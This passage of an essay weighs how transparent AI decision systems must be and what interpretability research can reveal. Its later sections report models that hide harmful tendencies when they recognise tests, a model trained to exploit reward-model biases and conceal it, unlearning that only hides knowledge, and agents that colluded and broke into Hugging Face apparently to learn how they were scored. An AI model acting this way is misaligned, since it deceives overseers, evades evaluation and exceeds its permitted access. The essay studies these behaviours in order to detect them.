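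Someone could still report that the network would have answered differently if the second pixel had been blue. That may be true of one picture and false of the next, so it does not make the network predictable, which Dennett's intentional stance requires. A simpler model that imitates the network might produce reasons in ordinary words, but nobody could check that the network's answers were based on them. Günther and Kasirzadeh conclude that people should ask for design explanations when a technical detail made an algorithm go wrong and when the algorithm is a proper black box.

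John Zerilli has proposed a test that does not require access to a network's real reasons. Peters (2022) reports in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* that Zerilli thinks an explanation is good enough if it lets people predict a system's outputs well above chance, and at least as accurately as human decision-makers' explanations let people predict their decisions. The dog example also does less damage to the equal-standard view than it seems to, since people cannot say how they recognise a dog either. It would do more damage if the network were refusing loans, because people can normally give some reasons for those decisions. Even then, a formula like the one above would not help the applicant. If nobody can state the reasons and the applicant is entitled to them, the bank should use a different system.

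### Reasons that bind the speaker

Peters thinks that human explanations often do better than machine explanations on Zerilli's own test. When people give a reason for a decision, others expect them to act on it in future, and they usually try to. Philosophers call this mindshaping. By describing their own minds, people commit themselves to thinking and acting in ways that fit the description.

Peters imagines a recruiter who says she rejected an applicant for lack of work experience. If her next decision treats a lack of experience as unimportant, her colleagues will criticise her for inconsistency rather than simply conclude that experience is only sometimes her reason. So even if experience played no part in the first rejection, saying that it did may lead her to consider it in later decisions.

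He contrasts her with a black box that predicts whether prisoners will reoffend. Suppose a separate program explains the predictions by approximating them with a simpler model. If age, ethnicity and criminal record are correlated in the data, the explanation might give a prisoner's age as the reason when the black box had used ethnicity. The explanation would often fit the output, but it would stay false until a programmer noticed, since it has no effect on the black box. Developers also have a reason not to let the simple model control the predictions, because the black box would then be redundant and any extra accuracy it provided would be lost.

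Some of Peters's evidence comes from the same choice blindness research that others use to support the equal-standard view. Participants who had been tricked into defending a face they had rejected chose that face when researchers later showed them the same pair. In Strandberg and colleagues' study of political opinions, the false feedback still affected participants a week later, especially those who had given reasons for their supposed view.

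These results show that people stick to a position they have defended, but not that a recruiter who cites work experience will apply that criterion to the next applicant. Peters also argues that because people rarely accuse each other of inconsistency, their stated reasons must be fairly reliable. But few people see enough of someone else's decisions to notice an inconsistency, and a rejected applicant usually sees only one. Peters claims only that human decisions are sometimes more transparent, and says he knows of no study that has compared how well the two kinds of explanation predict behaviour.

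Mindshaping also does little for the person who asked for the explanation. If a clerk had invented a reason for refusing CK her phone contract and then felt bound to follow it, later customers might have found him more predictable, but CK would still not have known why he refused her.

Peters also argues that the opacity of expert intuition can be less worrying than that of a neural network. A doctor may no longer be able to say why a diagnosis seems right, but her hunch may have grown out of rules that she once learned consciously and that her profession had examined, whereas a network's hidden processing comes from correlations in its training data. Peters acknowledges, however, that people absorb stereotypes through the same process.

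Defenders of the equal-standard view can reply that an institution can supply the commitment to stated reasons that a machine lacks. A bank that tells applicants it refuses people with arrears could regularly rerun its model on altered applications to check that arrears affect the decision, and replace the model if they don't. Peters leaves such combinations of people and machines out of his comparison. Language models also differ slightly from the explanation programs he describes, because they read what they have already written, so a reason given early in a conversation can affect later answers. But the next applicant's conversation will include that reason only if the bank adds it.

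### What people know about each other

The philosopher Scott Hill, in his 2024 reply to Zerilli and colleagues, is willing to accept that opaque AI is as transparent as a person. He denies that this is enough, because "AI fails to be opaque in the way that humans are opaque". People share a nature. The hidden processes behind their decisions evolved slowly in similar environments and vary relatively little between individuals, so people know roughly what to expect from each other. AI systems change quickly, learn from very different data and pursue different goals. Hill's argument is roughly this:

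1. People can rely on opaque human decision-makers because the processes they cannot see are stable, uniform and safe.
2. The hidden processes of opaque AI are less stable, less uniform and less safe.
3. The amount of transparency that is enough for a person may therefore be too little for an AI system.

Hill grants that defenders of the equal-standard view have a powerful answer to the worry that machines will repeat familiar human prejudices. They can reply that people have those prejudices too, and that compulsory software updates could do for machines what compulsory training does for professionals. But Hill thinks opaque AI could also discriminate in new and better-hidden ways, and pointing to ordinary human racism does not address that concern.

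The other danger he describes is catastrophe. Nick Bostrom and others fear that an AI system might find a strange way to carry out its instructions, such as turning the universe into paper clips. No human official would choose to do that, however obscure their motives. If the system could also give plausible reasons afterwards, as people do, the danger would be greater because those reasons would hide the process that ought to alarm people.

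Hill does not think he is applying a double standard. If new kinds of humans appeared who changed as fast as AI and might be as indifferent to other people's concerns, he would not entrust decisions to them either.

The pneumonia case supports Hill's point about unfamiliar faults, since doctors sent asthmatic patients to intensive care while the model learned to class them as low-risk. His argument about catastrophe is conditional on Bostrom being right, which he does not try to show. He argues only that pointing to human opacity does not answer Bostrom. A program that can only output a credit score has no means of causing the catastrophe Bostrom describes, so the argument supports a higher standard much more strongly for AI agents that can act in many settings than for a loan model.

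People can also easily overestimate how well they understand each other. In Nisbett and Bellows's study, readers rated a job applicant, and commonsense theories about what influences people were a poor guide to most of the ratings. So a loan applicant may be wrong about why a loan officer refused the loan, even though both are human. But the applicant does have a good idea of what the officer is very unlikely to do, and knowing that matters more for safety.

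### Punishment

A judge who takes bribes may go to prison, and a careless doctor may lose the right to practise. These threats give people a reason to behave well even when nobody can see how they reach their decisions. Nobody knows how to deter a credit model this way, so it seems reasonable to require it to be more transparent instead.

Punishment works only on conduct that people can control, however. A threat of dismissal would not have stopped Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers from favouring the stockings on the right, because they did not know they were doing it. Courts can also punish the companies that build and use a machine, but normally only if someone was careless, which is hard to prove if the developers wrote no bad rule and could not have foreseen what the network would learn. This supports a duty to keep records of how a system was designed and tested, although judges have no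 comparable duty to disclose how their brains work.

Strict liability would reduce the need for such records. A bank would have to compensate any creditworthy applicant it refused, even if it had not been careless. An applicant could win without anyone examining how the system made its decision, but would first have to discover that the refusal was wrong. And no company could compensate people for the kind of catastrophe Hill has in mind.

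### One fault in every copy

Suppose five lenders each wrongly refuse 2% of sound applicants. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all five refuse the same sound applicant is 0.02⁵, or about 3 in a billion. If all five use the same model and so make the same mistakes, the chance is 2%. The table shows the expected results for a million sound applicants who each apply to all five.

| | Independent mistakes | One shared model |
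|---|---|---|
| Wrongful refusals in total | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Applicants wrongly refused at least once | About 96,000 | 20,000 |
| Applicants wrongly refused by all five | Almost certainly none | 20,000 |

The shared model makes no more mistakes, and far fewer people suffer one. But everyone who does has nowhere else to go.

Real loan officers' mistakes are not independent, because officers may read the same credit file or share a prejudice. If all five officers wrongly refuse anyone with a feature that one sound applicant in 1,000 has, about one sound applicant in 1,000 will be refused everywhere, roughly 300,000 times the rate for independent mistakes. Human lenders can therefore shut people out too, though probably less consistently than five copies of one program. According to *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023), shared systems are increasingly common in lending and hiring, partly because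 few organisations can afford to build their own.

Lenders that buy models from different companies may still get similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 language models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong options at random. More accurate models agreed more often, even if they came from different companies. Some of this agreement may come from tempting wrong options or mistakes in the answer key, but probably not all of it.

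*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. These correlations are weaker evidence of shared reasoning than they appear, because two forecasters who each give a surprising event a 10% chance will be wrong by the same amount if it happens, even if they reasoned independently.

Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants would have received no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% received none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuited to the job, so the 20% figure is not a rate of wrongful exclusion.

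Hedden and Raghavan (2026) give the best answer to this argument in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*. If 90 firms each hire one of 100 candidates, ten candidates will be left without a job whether the firms use one algorithm or 90. With a shared algorithm, the runner-up at the first firm becomes the top candidate at the next. They argue that lending is similar because lenders have limited money and borrowers can take on only so much debt. The table above assumes that each lender approves everyone who passes a fixed mark, so the independent lenders serve 20,000 more people. If the number of loans were fixed, a shared model would change who went without a loan but not how many people did.

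This is a strong objection to the claim that shared models exclude more people, but it depends on people competing for a fixed number of places. Hedden and Raghavan leave medicine and criminal justice for future work. If every hospital used the model that associates asthma with low risk, asthmatic patients would be in danger at all of them, and the harm to them would not usually benefit anyone else.

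A shared algorithm can also waste information. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that sharing an algorithm can make a group's decisions worse overall even if the algorithm is more accurate for each member acting alone. In Hedden and Raghavan's simulations of hiring, firms with separate sources of information did better than firms sharing one equally good source. Firms that pooled all their information into one system made the best hires, though Hedden and Raghavan doubt that pooling would always be practical. They also note that sharing may make discrimination easier to find and correct, because every outcome depends on one algorithm.

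### Testing a machine and testing a person

A tester can copy a machine and rerun it on the same case, changing one fact at a time. Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) used this method in *Monocultural Biases* to study how ten language models choose job applicants. They wrote 760 vacancies, each with two candidates, and gave one candidate a name and graduation year that signalled a particular race, sex and age. They made eight versions of each case and ran each version 20 times, reversing the order of the candidates in half the runs, for a total of 121,600 decisions per model. They tested every model twice, before and after the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

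The models tended to prefer Black, female and younger candidates. After the later training, eight of the ten treated older candidates less favourably than before. Bone and colleagues also found that the share of candidates whom at least nine of the ten models would usually reject rose from 5.6% before the later training to 17.3% after it. If each model had rejected half the candidates at random, the share would have been about 1%. Much of the rise probably reflects better agreement about qualifications, which employers would welcome. But the share after the later training was 20.1% for older candidates and 14.5% for younger ones, and the two groups differed only in the graduation year listed.

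Researchers cannot test a human recruiter by showing her two versions of the same application, because she would remember the first and soon work out what they were testing. Nisbett and Bellows gave different readers different versions of their file, so they could not tell what had influenced any one reader. Researchers could instead compare a recruiter's real decisions about different people. But if she accepts about half of all applicants, they would need about 10,000 decisions on each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of two percentage points. Few recruiters make that many comparable decisions in a career.

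A machine whose workings nobody understands may be less opaque than a human judge in one important way, because people can test how it responds to different facts. Such tests would not satisfy someone who believes that an official owes each applicant due consideration, but they could expose the kind of prejudice that a human judge would sincerely deny having.

Only people who can run the machine have this advantage, and that usually excludes the applicant. The results apply only to the version tested and the facts varied, and a language model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. Bone and colleagues used short profiles and a forced choice between two candidates, so their results may not apply when a company gives a model full CVs.

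### Whether testing lowers the standard

The transparency we accept from people may be only the most they can get from each other, rather than the right amount. It may therefore be reasonable to require more transparency from machines, even if testing already reveals more about a machine than anyone knows about a judge.

Günther and Kasirzadeh mention that people, unlike machines, have a right to privacy that protects them from intrusive forms of transparency. If a quick and harmless test could show whether a judge gave longer sentences to Black defendants, defendants would have a good case for requiring it. People already accept stricter checks on each other where the checks are easy to carry out. Universities, for example, hide students' names from examiners without first proving that any particular examiner is biased. This suggests that the standard for people is low partly because a higher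 one would be too burdensome or invade their privacy. Where those obstacles are absent, the fourth premise of the equal-standard view loses much of its support, and the ease of testing becomes a reason to require more tests.

The case for a higher standard is stronger because copies of one model can make far more decisions than a person can. A test that finds and corrects a fault affecting one decision in 1,000 would prevent one mistake every two years for a judge who decides 500 cases a year. For a model that makes five million decisions a year, the same test would prevent 5,000 mistakes annually at little or no extra cost.

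A higher standard still has drawbacks. De Laat's *Algorithmic decision-making based on machine learning from big data* examines several objections to full transparency, including loss of privacy, gaming of the system and harm to companies' competitive position. These objections count against reading "as transparent as feasible" as a duty to publish everything, but none is a good reason to avoid private testing by an auditor.

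A bank can test a loan model with a few dozen named inputs far more thoroughly than it could test any loan officer, and it has little excuse not to. Testing is less adequate for a language model acting as an agent, because nobody can list all the situations it may meet and it may recognise the tests. A higher standard for such a system would have to include inspection of its internal workings, which is far more difficult than running the model again.

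## What reading models from the inside has shown

A law could require developers to inspect a language model's internal workings only if someone knew how. Unless inspection also found dangers that ordinary testing misses, the requirement would add cost without adding safety. Most interpretability researchers thought for years that the parts of a large network were too tangled to read one at a time, but in October 2026 one of the people who had helped establish that view said it was mistaken.

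### Five concepts in two neurons

The obvious way to read a network is to study its neurons, which are intermediate units like A and B in the loan network. A researcher collects the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly and looks for what they share. Some neurons in image networks respond to something simple, such as a curve. Many others respond to things with no apparent connection, and researchers call these neurons polysemantic, or "having several meanings". A well-known example in Google's image network InceptionV1 responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars.

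The leading explanation was superposition. A network in superposition represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, a 2023 essay for general readers, describes two neurons that represent five concepts. One way to do this is to space the concepts evenly around a circle:

| Concept | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
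|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Apple | 0.31 | 0.95 |
| Heart | −0.81 | 0.59 |
| Ship | −0.81 | −0.59 |
| Violin | 0.31 | −0.95 |

To check for a concept, the next layer multiplies each neuron's activation by the concept's number for that neuron and adds the results. If the input contains only a dog, "dog" scores 1.00 and no other concept scores above 0.31, so a threshold of 0.5 gives the right answer. If the input contains a dog and a heart, their activations add up to 0.19 on one neuron and 0.59 on the other. "Apple" then scores 0.62, while "dog" and "heart" score 0.19 each, so the network detects an apple that isn't there. This error matters little if dogs and hearts rarely appear together, and a layer with thousands of neurons has much more room to keep concepts apart.

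Someone who studied neuron 1 alone would find that it responded to dogs, apples and violins. They would learn nothing from the grouping, because the network could have put the concepts around the circle in another order and worked about as well. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata compares such a network to a knot that researchers have to untie before they can study anything.

Researchers usually untangle a model's activations with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite them as a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Early results on a tiny model with 512 neurons were encouraging, and included a feature that seemed to represent God. According to *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a 2026 follow-up, the method did less well on real language models. Different teams found different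 sets of features in the same model, and the "God" feature might turn out to respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text. The features also generally failed to beat simpler methods at useful tasks such as detecting lies. Even a good set of features only approximates the model, and its errors can mislead an inspector who relies on it.

### The cat-and-car neuron

Nick Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, co-wrote the 2020 paper that made the cat-and-car neuron famous. When he looked at the same images again, he saw that they shared a V shape, found in a cat's pointed face and in the front of a car seen at an angle. The neuron also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, but not to the face of a dobermann or the shell of a snail, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*.

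The pool table and the snail are better evidence than the label itself, because people are good at finding a common thread in any list. *The Beauty of Something Grown*, a sympathetic commentary, invents a neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit and insulin, and explains it by noting that Italy produces all of them. Such an explanation is worth little until it correctly predicts the neuron's response to something new. "V shape" covers objects that were not on the original list and rules out others. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that Cammarata revised his essay on 30 October to say that the neuron does still detect cats and cars, with the V shape as their shared feature, which would make the old description incomplete rather than false.

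Cammarata thinks that most apparently polysemantic neurons develop through a process he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron learns one pattern during training and then adds related ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". The final collection looks arbitrary to someone who did not see it develop, but unlike the grouping of dogs, apples and violins, it shows which things the model treats as similar.

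Another of Cammarata's examples appears in a review by the blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*. A neuron in a frontier language model responded mostly to "pr", but also to strings of seemingly random characters in web addresses and to some Bengali text. Cammarata thought he had finally found an arbitrary mixture. When he decoded the strings and translated the Bengali, he found more "pr" words. The neuron had looked incoherent only because he could not read the encoded strings and Bengali text that the model could process.

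Cammarata's most systematic evidence concerns the last layer of InceptionV1, where he and his colleagues had once found almost no neurons they could interpret. Researchers have since improved network designs for reasons unrelated to interpretability. Cammarata says that with these improvements, and with the same model size and training data, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret. If a shortage of neurons had made the original layer hard to interpret, the new one should be hard to interpret too. The comparison is a good one, although it depends on his judgement of what counts as easy to interpret.

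### What the 90% figure counts

Cammarata also made a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, a language model Alibaba released for anyone to download. He estimates that about 90% of its "neuron poles" have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand the remaining 2–4%. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of weights.

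A pole is the positive or negative end of a neuron's activity, so a neuron with one job when its activation is positive and an unrelated job when it is negative would count as two clean poles. If each pole independently had a 90% chance of being clean, both would be clean in about 81% of neurons. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons, each with two poles, so the 2–4% of poles that are unexplained still amount to between 65,000 and 130,000.

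News reports have compared the 90% with a much lower figure from a 2023 project, done when Cammarata worked at OpenAI. In that project, GPT-4 wrote short explanations of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* reports that the explanation captured more than half of the variance in a neuron's activity for only 5,203 of about 307,000 neurons, or 1.7%. According to the Hindustan Times article, Cammarata now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons from the same model.

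With a sample of 500, the sampling error is only about four percentage points either way, but the two projects used different tests. For example, a neuron's strongest responses might all be to V shapes, while its weaker responses, which make up most of its activity, follow no known pattern. The neuron has one main meaning, yet the label "V shape" could explain less than half of the variance in its activity. As thezvi points out, the 1.7% and 90% figures come from different measures. Some of the change comes from better tools and better models, and some from an easier test, but we can't tell from these figures how much each contributed.

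### Nanda's objections

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who replicated part of Anthropic's work on the J-space, was less impressed by the essay than many readers were. He did not consider it a significant update and thought it defined a single meaning too loosely, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026). He also doubts that anyone could guarantee a complete picture of what a neuron does. In his example, a neuron for pointed objects might also contribute to a plan to take over the world, but only when a neuron for socks is also active.

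The small loan network shows why this matters even when a model has no hidden plans. Unit A rises with an income or a guarantor and falls with arrears, so it could fairly be labelled "signs of reliability". Unit B does the reverse and could be labelled "signs of risk". Both labels are true, but an auditor could not learn from them that the bank refuses everyone with arrears, because that rule depends on how the network combines the units. A small change to the final constant would break the rule and leave both labels true.

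Cammarata does not think that labels are enough either. He now thinks less about what a neuron detects than about what it lets through to the rest of the network and what it blocks. He expects the work to get easier, because each explained neuron limits what its neighbours could be doing, as each solved clue does in a crossword. Understanding a whole network might then be easier than understanding only the parts that matter for safety. He also suggests that this might be most of what interpretability needs, but marks that idea as highly speculative. He and Nanda therefore differ mainly over whether explanations of single neurons will together explain behaviour, and nobody has shown that they do in a large model.

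Independent work by Arora, Wu and colleagues, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, also supports studying neurons. It reports that a language model's computation can be described about as sparsely using its own neurons as using the features of a sparse autoencoder. This let the researchers trace how information flows from neuron to neuron without training a second network. Such tracing addresses the concern about how neurons combine better than labels can.

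In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined both what activates a neuron and what it adds to the model's later computation. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B activates for a question about a password-cracking program and for one about the author of a Gospel. It looks polysemantic judging by its inputs, but in both cases it makes the model more likely to write "John", since the program is John the Ripper and the Gospel is John's. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They also found that a fact is usually spread over many neurons, though most of those neurons represent something related to it.

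None of this disproves superposition. A model with readable neurons might still represent further concepts as combinations of them. In the circle example, the first neuron helps to represent four concepts besides its own strongest one. Polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition either. Two neurons can represent two concepts by being active in the same direction for one and in opposite directions for the other. Each neuron then responds to both concepts, although there are only as many concepts as neurons.

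### A better test of whether a model is readable

The dispute is hard to settle partly because researchers mean different things by a single meaning. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* identifies five criteria in current research:

- The unit responds to a coherent set of inputs.
- It reliably detects a particular concept.
- A short description in ordinary language fits its behaviour.
- It plays one causal role in the model's computation.
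- Nobody can split it into smaller components.

A unit can meet one criterion and fail another. The "John" neuron has a single causal role, but a researcher who saw only the texts that activate it might not find them coherent. The cat-and-car neuron responds to a coherent set of shapes, but it would fail as a detector of V shapes if it missed half of all V shapes. A figure such as 90% means little without the criterion and threshold used to calculate it.

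A proper test of neuron descriptions would start with a random sample of neurons, so that researchers couldn't pick the ones they understood. One person or program would describe each neuron based on one set of texts. Another, seeing only the description, would predict how strongly the neuron responded to new texts, including ones that activate it weakly. Researchers should repeat the procedure with random combinations of neurons. If those scored 60% and real neurons scored 90%, much of the 90% would be due to the test being easy.

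*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper to Cammarata's essay, applies several of these checks. It tests whether a description of a neuron lets someone detect when the neuron is active, simulate its activity and write new text that activates it, and it includes random directions for comparison. It concludes that neurons can be described concisely and are predictable. All five authors work at Goodfire, which sells interpretability products, so an independent replication would carry more weight. Outsiders can attempt one because the weights of models such as Qwen3-32B are public.

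If a neuron passed all these tests, researchers would have shown only that they can read one part of the model. To show that they can read the model as a whole, they would have to use its parts to predict something about its behavior, such as which unusual request will make it behave badly, and then try that request. For safety, such predictions matter more than the share of neurons with a good label.

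Horvitz and West warned in June 2026 that understanding of AI systems is falling behind their capability. The work on GPT-2 XL supports their warning. OpenAI released the model in 2019, and seven years later the leading researcher studying it claims to know the main meaning of 70% of a sample of its neurons. Meanwhile, companies replace their best models every few months. Cammarata hopes AI agents will do most of the reading, so that inspection speeds up as the models improve. That might narrow the gap, but people would then have to trust the agents' accounts of what they found.

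### Words that give a model away

Partial understanding of a model can still be useful if it helps researchers catch dangerous behaviour. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in 2025 that training might give a model the ability to deceive people and an inclination to seek power, although nobody intended either. Deception is especially hard to catch from the outside, and he wrote that there was no solid evidence of these traits in real use because researchers could not catch models "red-handed" while they were thinking such thoughts.

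The Jacobian lens lists words that a model's internal state makes it more likely to say later. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues applied it to two models that researchers had trained to misbehave. One had learned to exploit the biases of reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training, and the lens showed "reward" and "bias". The other was disposed to write malicious code, and the lens showed "secretly" and "trick". In safety tests of other models, the lens showed "leverage", "manipulation" and "panic" even when the model's written text did not mention them.

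These results show that a model can contain signs of intent that don't appear in its output, but an auditor who knew nothing about the model might not have picked out the right words. "Bias" will also appear inside a model that is answering an innocent question about statistics, and "trick" inside one that is helping to plan a magic show. Suppose that one conversation in 10,000 is malicious, and that a set of warning words appears in 90% of malicious conversations and 1% of innocent ones. More than 99% of the alarms would then be false. The words would still help auditors choose which conversations a person should read, or which part of a suspicious model to investigate.

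### When the model recognises the test

Inspection has a clearer advantage where a model behaves well because it detects that it is being tested. Needham and colleagues measured this evaluation awareness in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). They gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked how likely each was to be a test. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored an AUC of 0.83, where 0.5 is guessing, and a group of people scored 0.92. Google has since released stronger models, so current systems are more likely to score above 0.83 than below it.

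Anthropic reported in 2025 that about 13% of the transcripts from its automated audits of Claude Sonnet 4.5 contained remarks by the model about being tested. A developer can count such remarks, but the count would leave out any cases where the model recognized a test without mentioning it.

Gurnee and colleagues found cases of this unspoken recognition. During safety tests, the lens sometimes showed the words "fake" or "fictional". When they removed these representations from the model's activations, the model sometimes revealed harmful tendencies that it had otherwise concealed. In those cases, it had passed the test because it treated the situation as invented.

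Suppose a model would do something harmful in 5% of real situations of a certain kind. If it recognises 80% of the tests and behaves well in all of those, testers will measure a rate of only 1%. Better disguised tests would help, but testers could not be sure the disguise had worked without a way to check whether the model had recognised the tests.

Removing a representation is crude, however, and could cause bad behaviour as well as expose it. A model that can no longer represent "fictional" loses the knowledge that it is in a test, but it might also misunderstand the request. A sensible control is to remove unrelated representations of the same size and see whether the harmful behaviour also appears. If it appears only when test recognition is removed, concealment is the better explanation.

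### Auditors with and without access

The most direct way to test whether opacity makes models less safe is to hide a fault in one and see who can find it. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model on documents describing 52 invented biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes containing chocolate. They then trained it to exploit most of these biases and to avoid admitting it. The model also exploited biases it had only read about, which showed that it had learned the general aim of pleasing reward models.

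Four teams who did not know what was wrong then investigated the model. Three could examine its weights and training data, and all three found the hidden objective. The fourth could only send the model messages and read its replies, and did not find the objective.

| Access | Teams | Teams that found the objective |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, training data and conversation | 3 | 3 |
| Conversation only | 1 | 0 |

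The result fits the case for inspection, but only four teams took part. If access had made no difference and one team was bound to fail, there was a one-in-four chance that it would be the team without access. The successful teams could also both inspect the network and search its training data, and searching for documents about reward models requires no understanding of the network's computation. Some of these teams used sparse autoencoders productively, but the experiment is stronger evidence for giving auditors more access in general than for reading activations in particular.

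Later in 2025, Anthropic gave the same problem to automated auditors, AI agents that could question the model and use interpretability tools. A single agent found the hidden objective in 13% of its attempts. When another agent combined the findings of many separate investigations, the rate rose to 42%. Access to a model's internals therefore doesn't guarantee that an auditor will find a fault, even when one certainly exists.

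A larger comparison was less favourable to inspecting models' internals. Sheshadri and colleagues built *AuditBench* (2026), a collection of 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country or opposition to AI regulation. Asking the models directly did not reveal these behaviours. An automated auditor investigated the models with different sets of tools. Tools that looked inside the models sometimes helped, but the auditor did best with external tools that used other AI models to generate a wide variety of prompts. Some interpretability tools worked well on their own but did not help the auditor, perhaps because it could not interpret their output.

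*AuditBench* seriously challenges the claim that only inspection can find hidden faults. But the faults it covers show up in a model's replies once someone asks the right question, and a varied set of prompts has a good chance of including that question. Such prompts would be much less likely to reveal the luggage scanner's flaw, which appears for one bag in a billion, or behaviour that a model suppresses whenever it detects a test.

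The collection also gives some evidence that planted faults are easier to find than natural ones. Models that learned their behaviour from documents describing it were easier to audit than models that learned it from examples. The model with the chocolate recipes was trained on plain English descriptions of its fault, which may have left unusually clear traces. A natural fault, like the asthma rule in the pneumonia model, arises from patterns that nobody wrote down. Researchers who plant a fault also know that it exists and when to stop looking.

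### Knowledge that a test cannot find

Developers sometimes try to make a model forget dangerous knowledge, a procedure called unlearning, and use an exam to check whether it worked. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined the internals of public models that had gone through unlearning for a cybersecurity exam. The models' scores had fallen, as intended, but most of the methods appeared to have hidden the knowledge rather than removed it, through mechanisms resembling a backdoor, a hidden trigger that switches a behaviour on or off.

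A developer who relied on the exam would conclude that the model was safe to release, but someone with the weights might find a way to switch the knowledge back on. This kind of finding is close to what a safety regulator would want from inspection. Shone and Dunlap did not need to understand the whole model, because they could compare each neuron before and after the change and focus on those that differed.

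Researchers have compared models that received extra training with their earlier versions to help an auditor find hidden behaviours. This comparison is less useful for faults that arise in a model's original training, because there is no earlier, healthy version to compare it with. Individual neurons detected harmful text better than keyword searches did, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A company that only wants to block harmful requests may therefore gain little from reading neurons.

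### Reading the agents' own words

The clearest use of a model's internal record after a real incident involved written reasoning instead of activations. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In August, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published its examination of the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration. It found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

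METR concluded that the attack seemed mainly intended to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked, not to steal the answers. The victim could tell from its own logs which systems the agents had entered, but not why, because the same intrusion could have served either purpose. Knowing the purpose helps a developer decide what to fix. If agents break in to learn how they will be scored, locking away the answers will not remove the reason for the next attack.

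The investigators were fortunate that the agents had to write things down to cooperate, since separate agents cannot read one another's activations. A single model that did the same planning in its activations would have left much less to read. Written reasoning can also omit what determined a decision, so METR's account of the motive is an inference. In an interview with Wiblin, Nanda said there were reasons to expect models' written thoughts to be informative, but called the arrangement "very fragile". METR read the text after the break-in, so its work shows that such text can explain an attack but does not show that anyone would have read it in time to stop one.

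### What a clean reading is worth

Suppose a developer believes there is a 10% chance that its new model has a hidden objective, and an audit finds nothing. If the auditor catches such objectives 42% of the time, as Anthropic's combined agents did, and never raises a false alarm, the chance falls only to about 6%. The drop is even smaller if natural faults are harder to find than planted ones. A positive finding can be far more useful because the auditor can test it. For example, if the lens shows "trick" while a model writes code, a programmer can check the code for one.

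Developers could also make inspection less informative by training against it. Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Words such as "honest" and "integrity" then appeared in the lens during uninterrupted conversations, and the model behaved better in them. Removing the new representations largely reversed the improvement, so in this case the words and the conduct were connected. But training a model until alarming words no longer appear might remove the words without changing its conduct.

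Outsiders have little chance to check for this in the most capable models. Anthropic ran the lens experiments on its own closed models and planted the fault that its four teams looked for. Outsiders can test methods on open models such as Qwen, but a method that works there may fail on a larger model with a different design. METR investigated agents it had not built, but an independent investigator can read a company's internal reasoning records only if the company hands them over.
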